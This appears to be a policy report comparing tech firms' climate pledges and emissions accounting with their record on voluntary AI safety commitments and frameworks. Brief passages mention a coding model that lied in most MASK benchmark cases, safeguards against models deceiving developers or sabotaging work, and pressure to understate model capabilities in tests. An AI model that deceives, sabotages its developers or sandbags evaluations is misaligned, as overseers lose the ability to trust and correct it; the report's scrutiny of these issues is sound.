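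Some of the 12-point difference may come from other corrections. Not every revision has favored Google. Its latest percentages imply that it has since raised its ambition-based total for 2024 from 11.5 million tonnes to about 12.3 million.

Google stopped counting carbon credits after 2022 and gave up its claim to be carbon neutral, which had rested on cheap offsets. It plans to start counting credits again in 2030, for removing carbon dioxide and for destroying "superpollutants", gases that warm the climate much more per tonne than carbon dioxide does. It has promised to publish the method before using it, but for now nobody outside Google can work out exactly what its net-zero target will require in 2030, the year it is due.

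The accountants' reviews don't settle any of this. Deloitte and Ernst & Young both excluded progress toward the companies' goals from their work.

### NewClimate Institute's ratings

The NewClimate Institute, a German think tank, assesses whether companies' climate pledges would lead to deep emissions cuts. Its *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* has a chapter on Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, covering their emissions targets and renewable electricity, both for data centers and for the factories that supply them.

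The think tank rated the overall integrity of Google's strategy "moderate" and that of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta "poor". It rated the quality of the targets alone "poor" for Google and Microsoft and "very poor" for Amazon and Meta, according to an AFP article in Gulf Times. Thomas Hay, the lead author, told AFP that the companies' targets "appear to have lost their meaning". Carbon Market Watch, which helped prepare the assessment, describes a "climate strategy crisis" in its summary, *Tech sector deep dive* (2025), but says better rules for setting targets could fix it.

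The ratings date from June 2025, so they don't reflect Microsoft's decision to stop counting short-term certificates or Meta's re-evaluation. They also cover only the pledges, not whether the companies report truthfully. Amazon, which has changed its pledge least, is in the lowest group for targets. A weak or distant pledge is easier to keep, so never having revised one means little by itself.

### Did AI outrun the plans?

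All four companies blame the speed of AI's growth. Brandt writes that Google is building AI infrastructure faster than the grid is decarbonizing, and cites fragmented markets, slow regulators and long waits for grid connections. Peterson and Swedeen say that Meta set its goals expecting steady growth and falling clean energy costs. Much of this is true. A company can sign a contract for a wind farm and then wait years for a grid connection, and few people in 2020 foresaw how much computing AI would need.

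The explanation fits the electricity figures less well than it first appears to. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2025, emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity Microsoft used fell by about a fifth, from 0.40 to 0.32 tonnes, whether because the grids improved or because Microsoft built in places with cleaner electricity. Its total emissions from electricity still almost tripled because it used 3.4 times as much.

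Much of the growth came from sources other than the electricity data centers use. By the market-based method that the companies use for their goals, about 70% of the increase in Microsoft's emissions since 2020 came from capital goods, the category that includes servers and buildings. At Meta, emissions from capital goods grew 58% in 2025 alone. Google's entire increase that year came from its supply chain, because it bought more hardware. Brandt points out that many of Google's suppliers are in Asia, on grids short of clean power, but that doesn't explain the increase, since those grids did not become 25% dirtier in a year.

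The companies chose how much equipment to buy. Alphabet told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, according to PPC Land, with about 60% going to servers and other machines. Yet in its 2025 report Google had listed the "rapid evolution of AI" among the factors outside its "direct control", which is hard to accept from a company doing so much to drive it. Google also has less excuse each year for being surprised, because it was already blaming AI investment for rising emissions in 2024 and has had two annual budgets since then in which to slow down.

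Some of the companies' choices directly involve fossil fuels. Brandt told Trellis that Google has not ruled out natural gas for new data centers, citing "market realities". A letter to Meta published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee says that two projects, Socrates and the El Paso data center, will emit millions of tons of greenhouse gases every year. It asks how this fits with the emissions cuts needed to limit warming and, if it doesn't, "why you don't think that matters".

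The companies' best defense is that they were competing with each other. If Google alone had slowed construction to protect its climate goal, customers could have gone to Microsoft or Amazon, and much of the pollution would have moved with them. This is a serious argument, but it differs from the one the companies make in public. It implies that they could have kept closer to their pledges but decided they would lose too much business by doing so.

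None of the original climate pledges made an exception for competition. Google still promises that AI's growth will not become "a rationale for lowering our environmental standards". Competition also puts pressure on safety frameworks, which companies have also revised, because a developer loses ground by holding back a risky model, just as it does by slowing construction. The history of the climate pledges is therefore more relevant to safety commitments than any emissions total.

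## Who sets and checks the emissions rules

When criticized for a flattering emissions figure, companies often reply that they follow the GHG Protocol and that an outside accounting firm checks their numbers. Google gave both answers to the Kairos Fellowship. The value of these answers depends on who writes the Protocol's rules and how closely the accountants check the numbers.

Two nonprofits run the GHG Protocol: the World Resources Institute, an environmental group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association. *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, describes how they produce a standard. A working group of outside experts develops proposals with the Protocol's staff. An Independent Standards Board then decides on them by a two-thirds majority, and a Steering Committee confirms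 that everyone followed the procedure.

The board had 11 members when the report appeared. Five came from business or finance, four from research, two from government or standards bodies, and none from environmental groups. Approval takes eight votes, so either the business and finance members or the researchers could block a standard by voting together. The report's author sat on the board and had filed a formal complaint about how the Protocol applied its own rules, so the account is well informed but comes from someone with a grievance. One of the criticisms was that the board published no minutes. The Protocol has since released a summary of the board's July 2026 meeting, with attendance and vote totals but no record of who argued for what.

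### What the revision would change

The current rules for market-based totals let companies match their electricity use with certificates by the year, and the certificates can come from a "market" as large as the United States and Canada combined. The Irish Times' *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech's bid to rewrite the rules* (2024), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, gives the example of a data center running at night in Virginia, on a grid with a lot of coal and gas, which can use certificates from a solar farm in Nevada.

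The GHG Protocol proposed two main changes for public comment in October 2025. Large companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* argues that a company cannot have consumed solar power at midnight without storage. The clean power would also have to be deliverable, meaning it came from the grid region where the company used the electricity, or from one that could plausibly send power there.

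The proposal has several provisions to make this easier. Smaller users could keep matching annually, and a "legacy clause" would protect contracts signed under the old rules. A company without hourly meter data could estimate it, most simply by spreading its annual use evenly over every hour. This estimate is crude for an office but fairly accurate for a data center that runs day and night.

Another change, which has had much less attention, concerns electricity that no certificate covers. Companies may currently use the grid's average carbon intensity if no residual mix is available. The draft would make them use the intensity of fossil fuel plants instead. Suppose a company has 100,000 uncovered megawatt-hours on a grid that averages 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour, while the grid's fossil fuel plants average 0.6. Its reported emissions would double from 30,000 to 60,000 tonnes for the same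 electricity.

Meta's market-based total of almost zero depends on annual matching, as does Microsoft's in North America, so both would probably rise under the proposal. Meta told the Financial Times that most of its certificates and other renewable investments were on the same grids as its data centers, so the hourly rule would probably affect Meta more than the deliverability rule.

### Google against Amazon and Meta

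In March 2023, Google proposed matching by hour and by grid. Amazon and Meta belong to a lobby group, the Emissions First Partnership, that wants to remove geographic limits and give a company credit for the emissions its purchases avoid.

Suppose a company uses 1,000 megawatt-hours from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which produces 400 tonnes of emissions. It also pays for 500 megawatt-hours from a solar farm in India that displaces coal power at 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Under the Emissions First approach, the company would subtract 400 tonnes and report zero. The same amount of wind power in Norway, where the grid is already very clean, might let it subtract only a few tonnes. Under Google's approach, neither purchase would count, because neither plant could supply the company's grid.

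Amazon and Meta's best argument is that cutting emissions helps the atmosphere equally wherever it happens, so money should go where it cuts the most. Lee Taylor, whose company REsurety sells data for this kind of accounting, asked the Financial Times: "If I'm going to spend $10, where does my $10 reduce carbon the furthest?" A strict hourly rule might push a buyer into paying for a very large battery on a grid that is already fairly clean. Companies might also just buy less clean energy, as Aaron Bergman of the think tank Resources for the Future told McDonnell (2025) in *Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint*. That loss could be considerable. Resources' *Is Accuracy the Right Criterion for Updating Greenhouse Gas Accounting Standards* cites an estimate from corporate buyers' own trade association that they drove as much as 41% of US investment in renewable energy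 between 2014 and 2024.

Google's side has two good arguments. An inventory should describe the electricity a company uses, and a solar farm in India does not supply a data center in Virginia. Hourly matching also makes clean power more valuable when and where it is scarce, which rewards storage and plants that run at night. Constellation, the largest operator of US nuclear plants, supports the change for this reason and would profit from it.

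The Emissions First method is weak because it relies on avoided emissions, which nobody can observe. They depend on an estimate of what power plants would have done without the purchase. Matthew Brander of the University of Edinburgh, who sits on the Protocol's working group, told the Financial Times that subtracting them would be "a Trojan horse in your greenhouse gas accounts". NRDC's *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting* likewise calls the approach a form of offsetting that would open loopholes. The partnership replied that it did not advocate using carbon credits to offset emissions from electricity.

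Neither proposal includes a check on whether a clean power plant would have existed anyway. This omission is serious because certificates cost so little. The average US forward price has been under $5 since at least 2022. At $5 each, certificates for all the electricity Microsoft used in fiscal year 2025 would cost about $185 million, less than 0.1% of its revenue.

Google's approach is the better way to measure a company's own electricity, while Amazon and Meta have the stronger case on where to spend additional money. The trouble comes from subtracting the results of one approach from those of the other. Google's position also isn't purely self-serving. About 35% of its electricity in 2025 had no carbon-free supply in the hour and on the grid where Google used it. Applying that share to its location-based total gives 5.3 million tonnes, nearly twice the market-based total it reports now.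 But Google has had years of practice and would find the new rule easier to follow than most of its competitors would. It already tracks clean power with hourly certificates, according to Stauffer (2026) in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*.

Microsoft's position is less clear. The Financial Times counted it among the supporters of Google's approach because it backed a "shift toward the use of more time and location-specific requirements", but added that Microsoft had endorsed neither proposal. McDonnell's account from December 2025 places it in neither group. A Microsoft employee, Avi Allison, helped draft the revision, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 TWG Meeting Minutes* (2025). At most, this evidence suggests that Microsoft leaned toward stricter matching in 2024.

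### Funding and lobbying

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have all given money to the GHG Protocol. Amazon says it last did so in 2022, but the Bezos Earth Fund, its founder's charity, gave $9.25 million in 2023. Amazon also paid for a paper arguing that companies in "more challenging markets" should be able to buy certificates from other countries. Meta sponsored a report in favor of flexible rules, and its authors presented it at a closed meeting with academics in June 2024. The Protocol told the Financial Times that funders get "no special access".

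Amazon and Meta were funders but did not get the draft they wanted. In July 2025 the board sent hourly matching and deliverability forward for consultation, a proposal much closer to Google's plan. Google was also a funder, so this doesn't prove that funding has no influence, but it doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that the largest companies write their own rules.

Nine of the working group's roughly 45 members then argued in *Require Annual Matching and “Reasonable Geographic Links* (2025) that the changes should be voluntary. In 2026 Apple, Amazon and more than 60 other firms warned that mandatory rules could raise electricity prices, reduce participation in clean energy markets and slow investment, as *Apple, Amazon Lead 60+ Firms to Ease Global Carbon Reporting Rules* reports. But 13 investors with more than $1.2 trillion in assets called for updated rules, according to Stone's *'No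 longer fit for purpose'*. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group, also accused the company of pressing the Protocol and other standards bodies for weaker rules, according to GeekWire (2026).

### The consultation results and the new timetable

The Protocol published the results on July 29, 2026. It had received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Of the 909 respondents who answered on hourly matching, 70% gave it little or no support, according to OneStop ESG. Among companies, 82% did. Opposition to deliverability was somewhat lower, at 59% of 875 respondents. Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* lists the main objections to hourly matching: it would discourage companies from buying clean energy, it would be hard to administer and audit, and it should be optional.

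These percentages depend on who responded as much as on what informed people think. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, while nonprofits and academics sent 13%, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Nonprofits and academics split about evenly on hourly matching. Companies that would have to do more work and report higher emissions had a reason to object, though some of their practical concerns are probably justified.

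Tim Mohin, the Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". That is hard to reconcile with the 70% who gave little or no support to the draft's main proposal, unless many of them wanted to make the standard stricter in a different way. Some did ask for a rule that would count only newer clean energy projects.

The board had already begun looking for a compromise two weeks earlier. The GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a summary of the July 14 meeting, reports a poll in which more than two-thirds supported developing two separate market-based figures. One would require clean power to match electricity use by hour and place and to come from additional capacity. The other would keep annual matching and broad or no geographic limits. The board has not decided whether companies must report both. If both were optional,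 a company could publish whichever was lower, and readers would be worse off than they are now.

The Emissions First camp may also get part of what it wants, because the Protocol is developing a separate statement in which companies would report how their projects affect emissions elsewhere. For now, the GHG Protocol (2026) tells companies that want to try this to report these figures separately, "without netting between categories". A company could report the emissions avoided by the solar farm in India but could not subtract them from the emissions of a data center in Virginia.

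The second consultation has not opened. The GHG Protocol (2025) had planned to hold it in 2026 and publish the new standard in 2027. It has since decided to merge its corporate standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and now plans to hold a single consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish in the last quarter of 2028. Companies would then get several years to adopt the new rules, so Google, Microsoft and Meta will probably measure progress toward their 2030 goals under the current ones.

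Some hourly data may arrive sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, a voluntary body that approves companies' climate targets, has left hourly matching optional in its new standard. But it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026).

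### What the accountants' letters cover

Each accountant's letter gives "limited assurance", which means that after a review, the accountant is "not aware of any material modifications" (changes large enough to matter to a reader) that the figures need. A full examination gives "reasonable assurance", in which the accountant states an opinion that the figures are right in all material respects.

| Company | Accountant and date | Covered | Not covered |
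|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ernst & Young, May 21, 2026 | Scopes 1 and 2 for 2025 | Scope 3 |
| Google | Ernst & Young, June 22, 2026 | Emissions in all three scopes, energy and water for 2025 | The rest of the environmental report |
| Microsoft | Deloitte, July 9, 2026 | The main tables for fiscal year 2025 | Earlier years and data for individual sites |

All three letters describe the assurance from a review as "substantially lower" than that from an examination, because the accountants do much less work. Ernst & Young mainly asked Google's staff questions, studied how the company collects its data and looked for figures that seemed unusual. Deloitte did similar work. For selected figures, it also checked the arithmetic, compared the numbers with underlying records or watched staff collect them.

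Suppose a meter at one data center has read 10% too low for years. A review could easily miss the error, because this year's figure would look normal beside last year's and the staff would answer every question honestly. An examination would be more likely to find it, for example by comparing the meter with the utility's bills. The risk is real, since Microsoft restated its water withdrawals after Deloitte had reviewed the original total.

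Ernst & Young's letter covers only Amazon's Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions, which come to about 19 million tonnes, less than a quarter of the 80.9 million Amazon reported for 2025. Deloitte's letter, which Microsoft prints in its fact sheet, covers only the latest year and not the older figures, many of which Microsoft has revised. Any growth rate calculated from the fact sheet therefore compares a reviewed figure with an unreviewed one.

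Google's letter does cover Scope 3, but much of that total is an estimate. Google used data from its suppliers and other partners for about 2% of its emissions from purchased goods and services and about 7% of those from capital goods such as servers. For the rest, it relied on models, industry averages and how much it spent. It also combines emissions from capital goods with those from customers' use of its devices, citing business confidentiality, so readers can't see exactly how much comes from building data centers.

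Even a full examination would not show whether the company had chosen an informative measure, because the accountants test the figures against criteria that the company selects. For most emissions, these are the GHG Protocol's standards, which allow both of Google's Scope 2 totals. For the claim of 100% renewable electricity, the criterion is Alphabet's own formula. Ernst & Young found no sign that Alphabet had misapplied the formula, which does not establish that Google's data centers ran on renewable power.

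Limited assurance is still useful because it makes an invented total harder to publish. Staff would have to deceive an outside firm that has its own reputation to protect. But limited assurance offers little protection against a company choosing a calculation method that makes its emissions look lower.

### From voluntary to required reporting

Governments increasingly build the Protocol's rules into law. Linklaters' *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting* (2025) lists regimes in the EU, the UK and California that are based on them. A private board's decision about hourly matching can therefore change what companies must report by law, which helps explain why they lobby the board so hard. The dispute over certificates matters less under the international accounting standard for climate disclosure, which requires only location-based totals.

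California's SB 253 is the most important of these laws for American AI companies. Its first deadline has passed, and its Scope 3 requirement remains on hold. The law as enacted calls for limited assurance at first and reasonable assurance from 2030. If California keeps that schedule, companies will need stronger checks on their Scope 1 and 2 figures than the reviews Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy today.

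The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive separately requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, renewable energy and reuse of waste heat to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and the deadline since then has been May 15 each year. The reports cover individual sites, a level of detail that company-wide totals lack. But the public sees only combined figures, because the rules keep each site's data confidential.

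The EU AI Act goes further in one respect, because it applies to the model itself. Developers of general-purpose models must document a model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing power they used if they don't know it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. Under the original timetable, the European Commission could enforce it from August 2026. Developers don't have to publish the documentation but must give it to regulators on request, so officials in Brussels could obtain an energy figure for a model from OpenAI or Anthropic that nobody outside the company has seen.

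American states have also used consumer protection law. In 2025 a group of state attorneys general sent a letter accusing Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta of making deceptive claims about renewable energy. The letter has no legal force of its own. The companies have a good defense in the Green Guides, the Federal Trade Commission's advice on environmental marketing. Under the guides, a company can make a renewable energy claim if it has matched its fossil fuel electricity with certificates. But the guides are not binding law, and a deception case depends on whether a claim would mislead a reasonable consumer, which the accountants did not test.

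## The same firms' record on voluntary safety commitments

AI safety reporting has no equivalent of the GHG Protocol. The nearest thing to a common standard is two sets of promises companies made to governments, at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Both are short and loosely worded, so when people dispute whether a company kept its word, they often disagree about what it promised.

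### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model. The other five commitments cover sharing information about risks, helping outsiders report flaws, labeling AI-generated content, studying harm to society, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Nine more companies signed over the following year, but xAI did not.

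xAI did join the other six companies discussed here in signing the Seoul commitments, which go further. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do on reaching one. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. None of the four climate pledges committed a company to stop building data centers if its emissions rose too far.

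The Seoul text also has several loopholes. It covers only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Companies may withhold commercially sensitive details, and they may change their approach if they publish their reasons. They promised to report on their models but set no deadline.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Only ten of the sixteen original signatories are among them. The other six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

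The US government has since arranged further voluntary measures, in a framework for evaluating advanced models. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether companies follow it.

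### Two attempts to score the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what the 16 White House signatories had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. They searched each company's public documents and gave a point for each indicator they found enough evidence for. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

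The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, based on evidence the institute gathered up to June 3, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, using 37 indicators and choosing their own weights.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Safety Index, overall grade, 2026 | Safety Index, grade for safety framework |
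|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- |
| Google | 77% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D |

The 16 companies scored an average of 53% on the White House commitments, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies missed points when Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. A company with excellent security would score zero for security if it published nothing about it. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero for protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher number can't be right, because with eleven companies at zero and none above two-thirds, the average could be at most 21%.

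Some points were also easy to earn. Eight of the companies made no image or audio models, so they automatically met the indicators on labeling such content. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The indicators for public reporting are the most telling, because the companies promised to publish this information, so a missing report is a failure to keep the commitment. OpenAI, the top scorer, missed two of these seven indicators, which covered reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which are also useful to advertise.

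The Safety Index doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises. A company could keep every promise it made and still get a poor grade because the reviewers thought the promises too weak. The grades also reflect matters such as military contracts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly.

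Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.31 out of 4.3, a C+, in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It now scores 2.28, a C. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is more substantial, though xAI didn't answer the institute's questionnaire and may have lost credit for work it never described.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score higher than Meta in both exercises. The results agree partly because both exercises give companies credit for publishing documents, and a high score doesn't guarantee that those documents are accurate. No dispute like those below involves Microsoft or Amazon, but their records are also the least examined, and both have attracted less scrutiny as developers of frontier models.

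### Late and missing system cards

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said that it outperformed competitors by "meaningful margins". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company published the model card three weeks later. The card was six pages long, and according to Fortune, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google published a longer report in late June. It called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said it had always planned to publish the details with the final version.

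That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google has a reasonable defense on timing, since the Seoul commitments set no deadline and the company did eventually publish. But the public was already using the preview in March, and a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model. Google published no report for the first three weeks, and the one it then released lacked detail for about ten more.

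Google's position on outside testing is weaker. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, "if at all". Google did not answer an early press question about whether it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with governments. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports that Google told TIME in August that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the March release. In its statement to Nolan, Google wrote that "as part of our development process" its models undergo checks by the institute and others. This is true if development continued until the final version in June. But most readers would think the institute tested the model before the public could use it, so the statement belongs with the favorable presentations.

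OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in 2025. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition gives this argument some support, so OpenAI probably didn't break a promise by omitting the report. But the exemption is generous, because a company that releases several models at once can treat all but the strongest as outside the rules, however many people use them.

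xAI could not make the same argument about Grok 4, its flagship model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described the release in July of that year. Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, but it was about as brief as Google's first one for Gemini.

xAI was also late with its safety framework. In February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. It then set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reports. The finished document is dated August 20, six months after the summit in France. Most of what xAI had promised was therefore missing for half a year, in plain view of anyone who looked for it.

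### Companies interpreting their own rules

A company that publishes a safety framework also decides how to interpret it. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) describes thresholds that it "may utilize" to manage risk. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, one threshold was that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9% on MASK.

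xAI replied that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, argues that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. That seems right, and xAI could have written the exception into its framework a week earlier. But nobody disputes the 71.9%. The score was accurate and only the reading of the rule was favorable, much as Google can report rising emissions accurately while missing its climate goals. xAI put a new framework into effect on June 30, 2026, too late for the Safety Index to assess it (xAI (2026) calls it the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework").

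In January 2026, California's SB 53 took effect and required large developers to follow their published frameworks. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's argument that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at this rating against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

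OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. It conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Encode's founder is one of the Safety Index reviewers, so the industry's critics are not all independent of one another.

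To its credit, OpenAI disclosed its interpretation, but it did so in the document that announced the release, when a clarification could no longer constrain the decision. The disclosure's placement also matters. Gallagher notes that the card's introduction refers to "activating associated safeguards", while OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Amazon similarly puts its largest emissions figure in a footnote.

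California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so even a finding against OpenAI would cost it little money. But after such a finding, OpenAI's public claim that it complied would look less like a favorable interpretation and closer to a false statement.

The case closest to a false statement involves Google. On February 12, 2026, it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the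 launch.

The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, Google's first answer was false, and the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days without a published evaluation. Gallagher bases this inference on the timing and a jump in scores, but extra computing time when answering can also raise scores a great deal. The evidence does establish that the new evaluations were not public for a week.

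### How the promises to pause changed

The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the most important part of a safety framework and the most expensive to keep. The Safety Index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or abandoned it. Anthropic's changes are the best documented because the company publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a list of revisions.

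| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | Short intervals led to rushed testing |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No unconditional promise to pause | Less careful rivals would move ahead |
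| 3.1 (April 2026) | States that Anthropic remains free to pause | Readers found the earlier text unclear |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request outside review of risk reports | Part of a wider role for the trust |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Tracks the threat more closely |

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

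Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them.

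Neither situation looks likely at the moment. Anthropic has no clear lead, because its rivals release comparable models every few months, and a single careless competitor near the frontier would rule out the other situation. The promise therefore lapses in the kind of race that most worried the people who asked for it.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for dropping its commitment to pause. Its thresholds were vaguer than it had expected, so tests could neither show that a model was safe nor prove that it was dangerous. Governments had not acted as it had hoped. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the security it had envisaged for later models. Anthropic says it could have defined the later requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but argues that admitting the problem was more honest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, confirms that Anthropic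 dropped the pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further reason, which Gallagher quotes. The old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could have forced a ruinous delay. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to that pressure. Still, a strict promise to pause gives a company a motive to shade its test results, and loosening the promise weakens that motive. The capability reports in Anthropic's system cards may therefore have become more believable in February 2026, even though the company's promises about what it would do became less valuable.

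Gallagher also objects that, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, so California cannot enforce the parts that matter most. Google similarly publishes a full emissions inventory but measures its climate goal against a smaller total. These arrangements favor the companies but are not hidden, since readers can find both versions in each case.

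OpenAI loosened its promise earlier, in the 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework. One Safety Index reviewer said the update "leaves room for adjustments on requirements" if competitors behave differently. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's, since a safeguard that only one developer applies may not reduce the overall danger by much. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival had lowered its standards enough to justify lowering its own.

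The evidence on Google and Meta is thinner. One reviewer concluded that Google had effectively voided its earlier frameworks' promises to pause, and that Meta had also backslid. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers considered it a weakness that every developer's framework lets the company be less strict if its rivals are. Other revisions expanded the frameworks. Google's now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's explains in more detail how the company identifies risks.

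The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach by publishing and explaining the changes, so these revisions are neither false nor missing reports. But it also commits companies not to deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain, with no exception for what rivals do. The four companies have therefore kept their promise to be open about changes better than their promise about deployment. The changes follow the same pattern as the climate pledges, including the appeal to competition, except that the safety frameworks state the competitive reason openly.

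### What the companies gave up

A company that cared only about its reputation would publish a safety framework, because it would give up little by doing so. It would be much less willing to lose sales, time or standing to follow it.

Describing its testing schedule put OpenAI at a slight disadvantage. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing relates to its own staff's use of a model. OpenAI acknowledged that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", and the institute then recommended that it assess the risks of internal use earlier. The institute made no such recommendation to Anthropic or Google, which had disclosed less on the subject.

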